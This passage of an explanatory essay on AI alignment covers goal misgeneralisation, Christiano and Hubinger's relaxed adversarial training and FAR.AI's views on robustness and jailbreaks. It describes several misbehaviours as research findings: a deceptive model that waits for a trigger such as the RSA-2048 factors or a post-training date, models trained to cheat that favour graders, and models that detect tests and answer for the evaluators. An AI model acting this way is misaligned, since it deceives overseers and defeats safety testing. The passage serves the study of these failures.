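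These results do not show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward, because the tested versions had no safety training. The tendency also varies between models. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised Kimi K2.5's average shift only from 2 to 15 points.

### Mistakes of competence and wrong goals

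An AI that does something harmful in an unfamiliar situation may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Such an agent can still play skilfully in a new level while heading for the wrong thing. In Hubinger's terms, its capabilities generalise but its objective does not.

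KataGo's blunder with rings of stones is a failure of competence. The program still chooses moves that it rates as winning, and when a deeper search reaches the capture, it often switches to a move that saves the game. An agent with a goal other than winning would have no reason to change its move when it found that it was about to lose.

The rules of Go also helped give KataGo the right goal, because they determine who won every game it trained on. There are no such rules for honesty or concern for people, so developers have to rely on examples and fallible judges. The Go results are therefore direct evidence about learned judgements but only indirect evidence about learned goals.

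The two kinds of failure are connected, however, because a goal may depend on a learned concept. If an AI aims to avoid harming people but misjudges which actions harm them, better information can correct its mistakes. But if its goal is to minimise the output of its own flawed harm detector, better information may only help it find harms that the detector misses. Researchers still dispute whether today's failures reflect concepts unlike human ones, but the consequences of such a difference would depend on how the AI uses the concept to make decisions.

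The strongest reply is that an AI's values need not match human ones exactly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if a very powerful AI pursued them to the extreme, but he thinks developers can avoid building such an AI.

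He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, because of what those actions are. Its idea of a forbidden action can be imperfect as long as it rejects the dangerous options it actually faces. He compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for practical use even though adversarial images can fool them.

Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that plans hard towards some result may find a harmful action that its rules do not quite forbid. Its planning would then search for errors in those rules, much as best-of-N selection searches for errors in a judge. He hopes to reduce the danger by limiting the AI's opportunities to do harm as well as shaping its motives. But he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives.

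### Worst-case guarantees and relaxed adversarial training

A guarantee for every input is more plausible if it does not require the AI to be right every time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals Hubinger builds on, asks only that a model always behave "acceptably". He wants this standard to be strict enough that developers could be happy with any model that always met it and also did well on average, but lenient enough that meeting it would not make training much harder. Deceiving people may be unacceptable, but honest mistakes are acceptable, so KataGo could meet the standard even if it lost every ring it built.

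Adversarial training is one way to enforce the standard, but the attacker's search for unacceptable behaviour may miss failures. If each new failure took twice as long to find as the one before, searching a thousand times as long would find only about ten more.

Some inputs are also practically impossible to produce during training. Hubinger's example, which he credits to Christiano, is RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors, which it could check with one multiplication. An attacker could not supply them during training without factoring the number, which is extremely hard. A simpler signal would be a date after the end of training.

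Christiano's answer is to let the attacker describe an input instead of producing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave if it received such an input. The descriptions need limits, because no model could be expected to behave well on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone".

Hubinger proposes to weight each description by how likely it is to come up. If α is a description and U is unacceptable behaviour, the attacker looks for the description with the highest value of

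P(α) · P(U | α)

and training penalises the model accordingly. For example, if a situation has a 1% chance of arising in use and the model would behave unacceptably in 20% of such cases, the product is 0.2%. The product is the probability that the situation arises and the model then behaves unacceptably, so the total risk can't be lower. It may be much higher if the attacker has missed other situations, so a low value is reassuring only after a very good search.

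The proposal also depends on an overseer that can predict how a model would behave in situations that nobody can create. Hubinger suggests using a strengthened version of the model itself, with people involved at least at first, along with tools for inspecting the model's internals. Those tools would have to work even if the model were trying to deceive them. Altering a model's activations during training also removes the need to find real inputs, but it does not provide such an overseer.

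Early experience with ordinary adversarial training was discouraging. In *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training* (2022), Redwood Research tried to build a filter that would reject every story continuation in which someone gets hurt. Redwood later added a note that the report had been too positive given its "somewhat weak results".

### A low risk of catastrophe

It may be impossible to align a model on every input. Existing guarantees for language models cover only small changes to an input, and people are not fully robust either. FAR.AI gives the example of cult members who have lost their possessions, liberty and sometimes lives. In 2023, it proposed a useful definition under which adversarial robustness is solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can still cause smaller losses. It published rough personal estimates of a 20%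 chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

It suggests a more realistic aim, a low probability of catastrophic error on inputs that occur naturally or that somebody can find. This probability is

Σ P(x) · P(catastrophe | x), summed over all inputs x

P(x) has to include inputs that attackers choose, because a string that would never occur by chance can become common once someone discovers it.

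Not every exploitable error is catastrophic. FAR.AI imagines a self-driving car whose learned reward is 1 for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the learned reward would still strongly discourage crashing.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this distinction to argue for the safety of a system trained by debate. The argument allows for some bad outputs and relies on continued training during use to keep their share below a limit. This may be enough where a few mistakes do little damage. But where a single mistake could be irreversible, training the system afterward would be too late, so developers would also need stronger guarantees or tight limits on what the system can do.

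### Jailbreaks as misuse, and exploitability as a safeguard

Developers mostly treat jailbreaks as misuse, in which a person gets a model to help with something like a cyberattack. The harmful aim is the person's, so on this view a jailbreak reveals little about what the model would do on its own, and developers should handle it like other security problems, with filters, monitoring and restricted access.

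FAR.AI does not expect exploited AI systems to cause catastrophes directly, and it thinks an aligned but exploitable system would not necessarily be dangerous. Its main concern is that a powerful system will exploit the AI models meant to align it. It also worries that an exploitable AI could not restrain hostile people or misaligned AIs. Gleave and colleagues therefore call for "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which should keep working even if some of the AI models involved are exploitable.

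The misuse view fits the suffix attacks well, since the attacked model follows the attacker's request and shows no sign of pursuing its own aim. It does not cover a reward model with a similar weakness, which could train another system to behave badly even if nobody involved intended harm.

Exploitable weaknesses can also help people control a dangerous AI. A system that fails on inputs people can find is easier to test and may be easier to stop. An amateur beat a Go program far stronger than himself because he knew its weakness. The kind of search that finds jailbreaks might also find inputs that make an AI reveal a hidden aim. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, which let them test whose preferences it followed.

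In 2023, FAR.AI described most known adversarial failures as incompetence and took them as a sign that transformative AI was further away. AI systems have since become much more capable while attacks have continued to work, so these failures are now only weak reassurance that transformative AI is far off.

People can exploit an AI's weakness only if they find it in time and can still give the AI the necessary input. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Højmark and colleagues found examples in which models identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Hostile people and other AIs could exploit the same weaknesses. Developers therefore benefit most from exploitability before release, while they control the model and can repeat their searches as often as they like.
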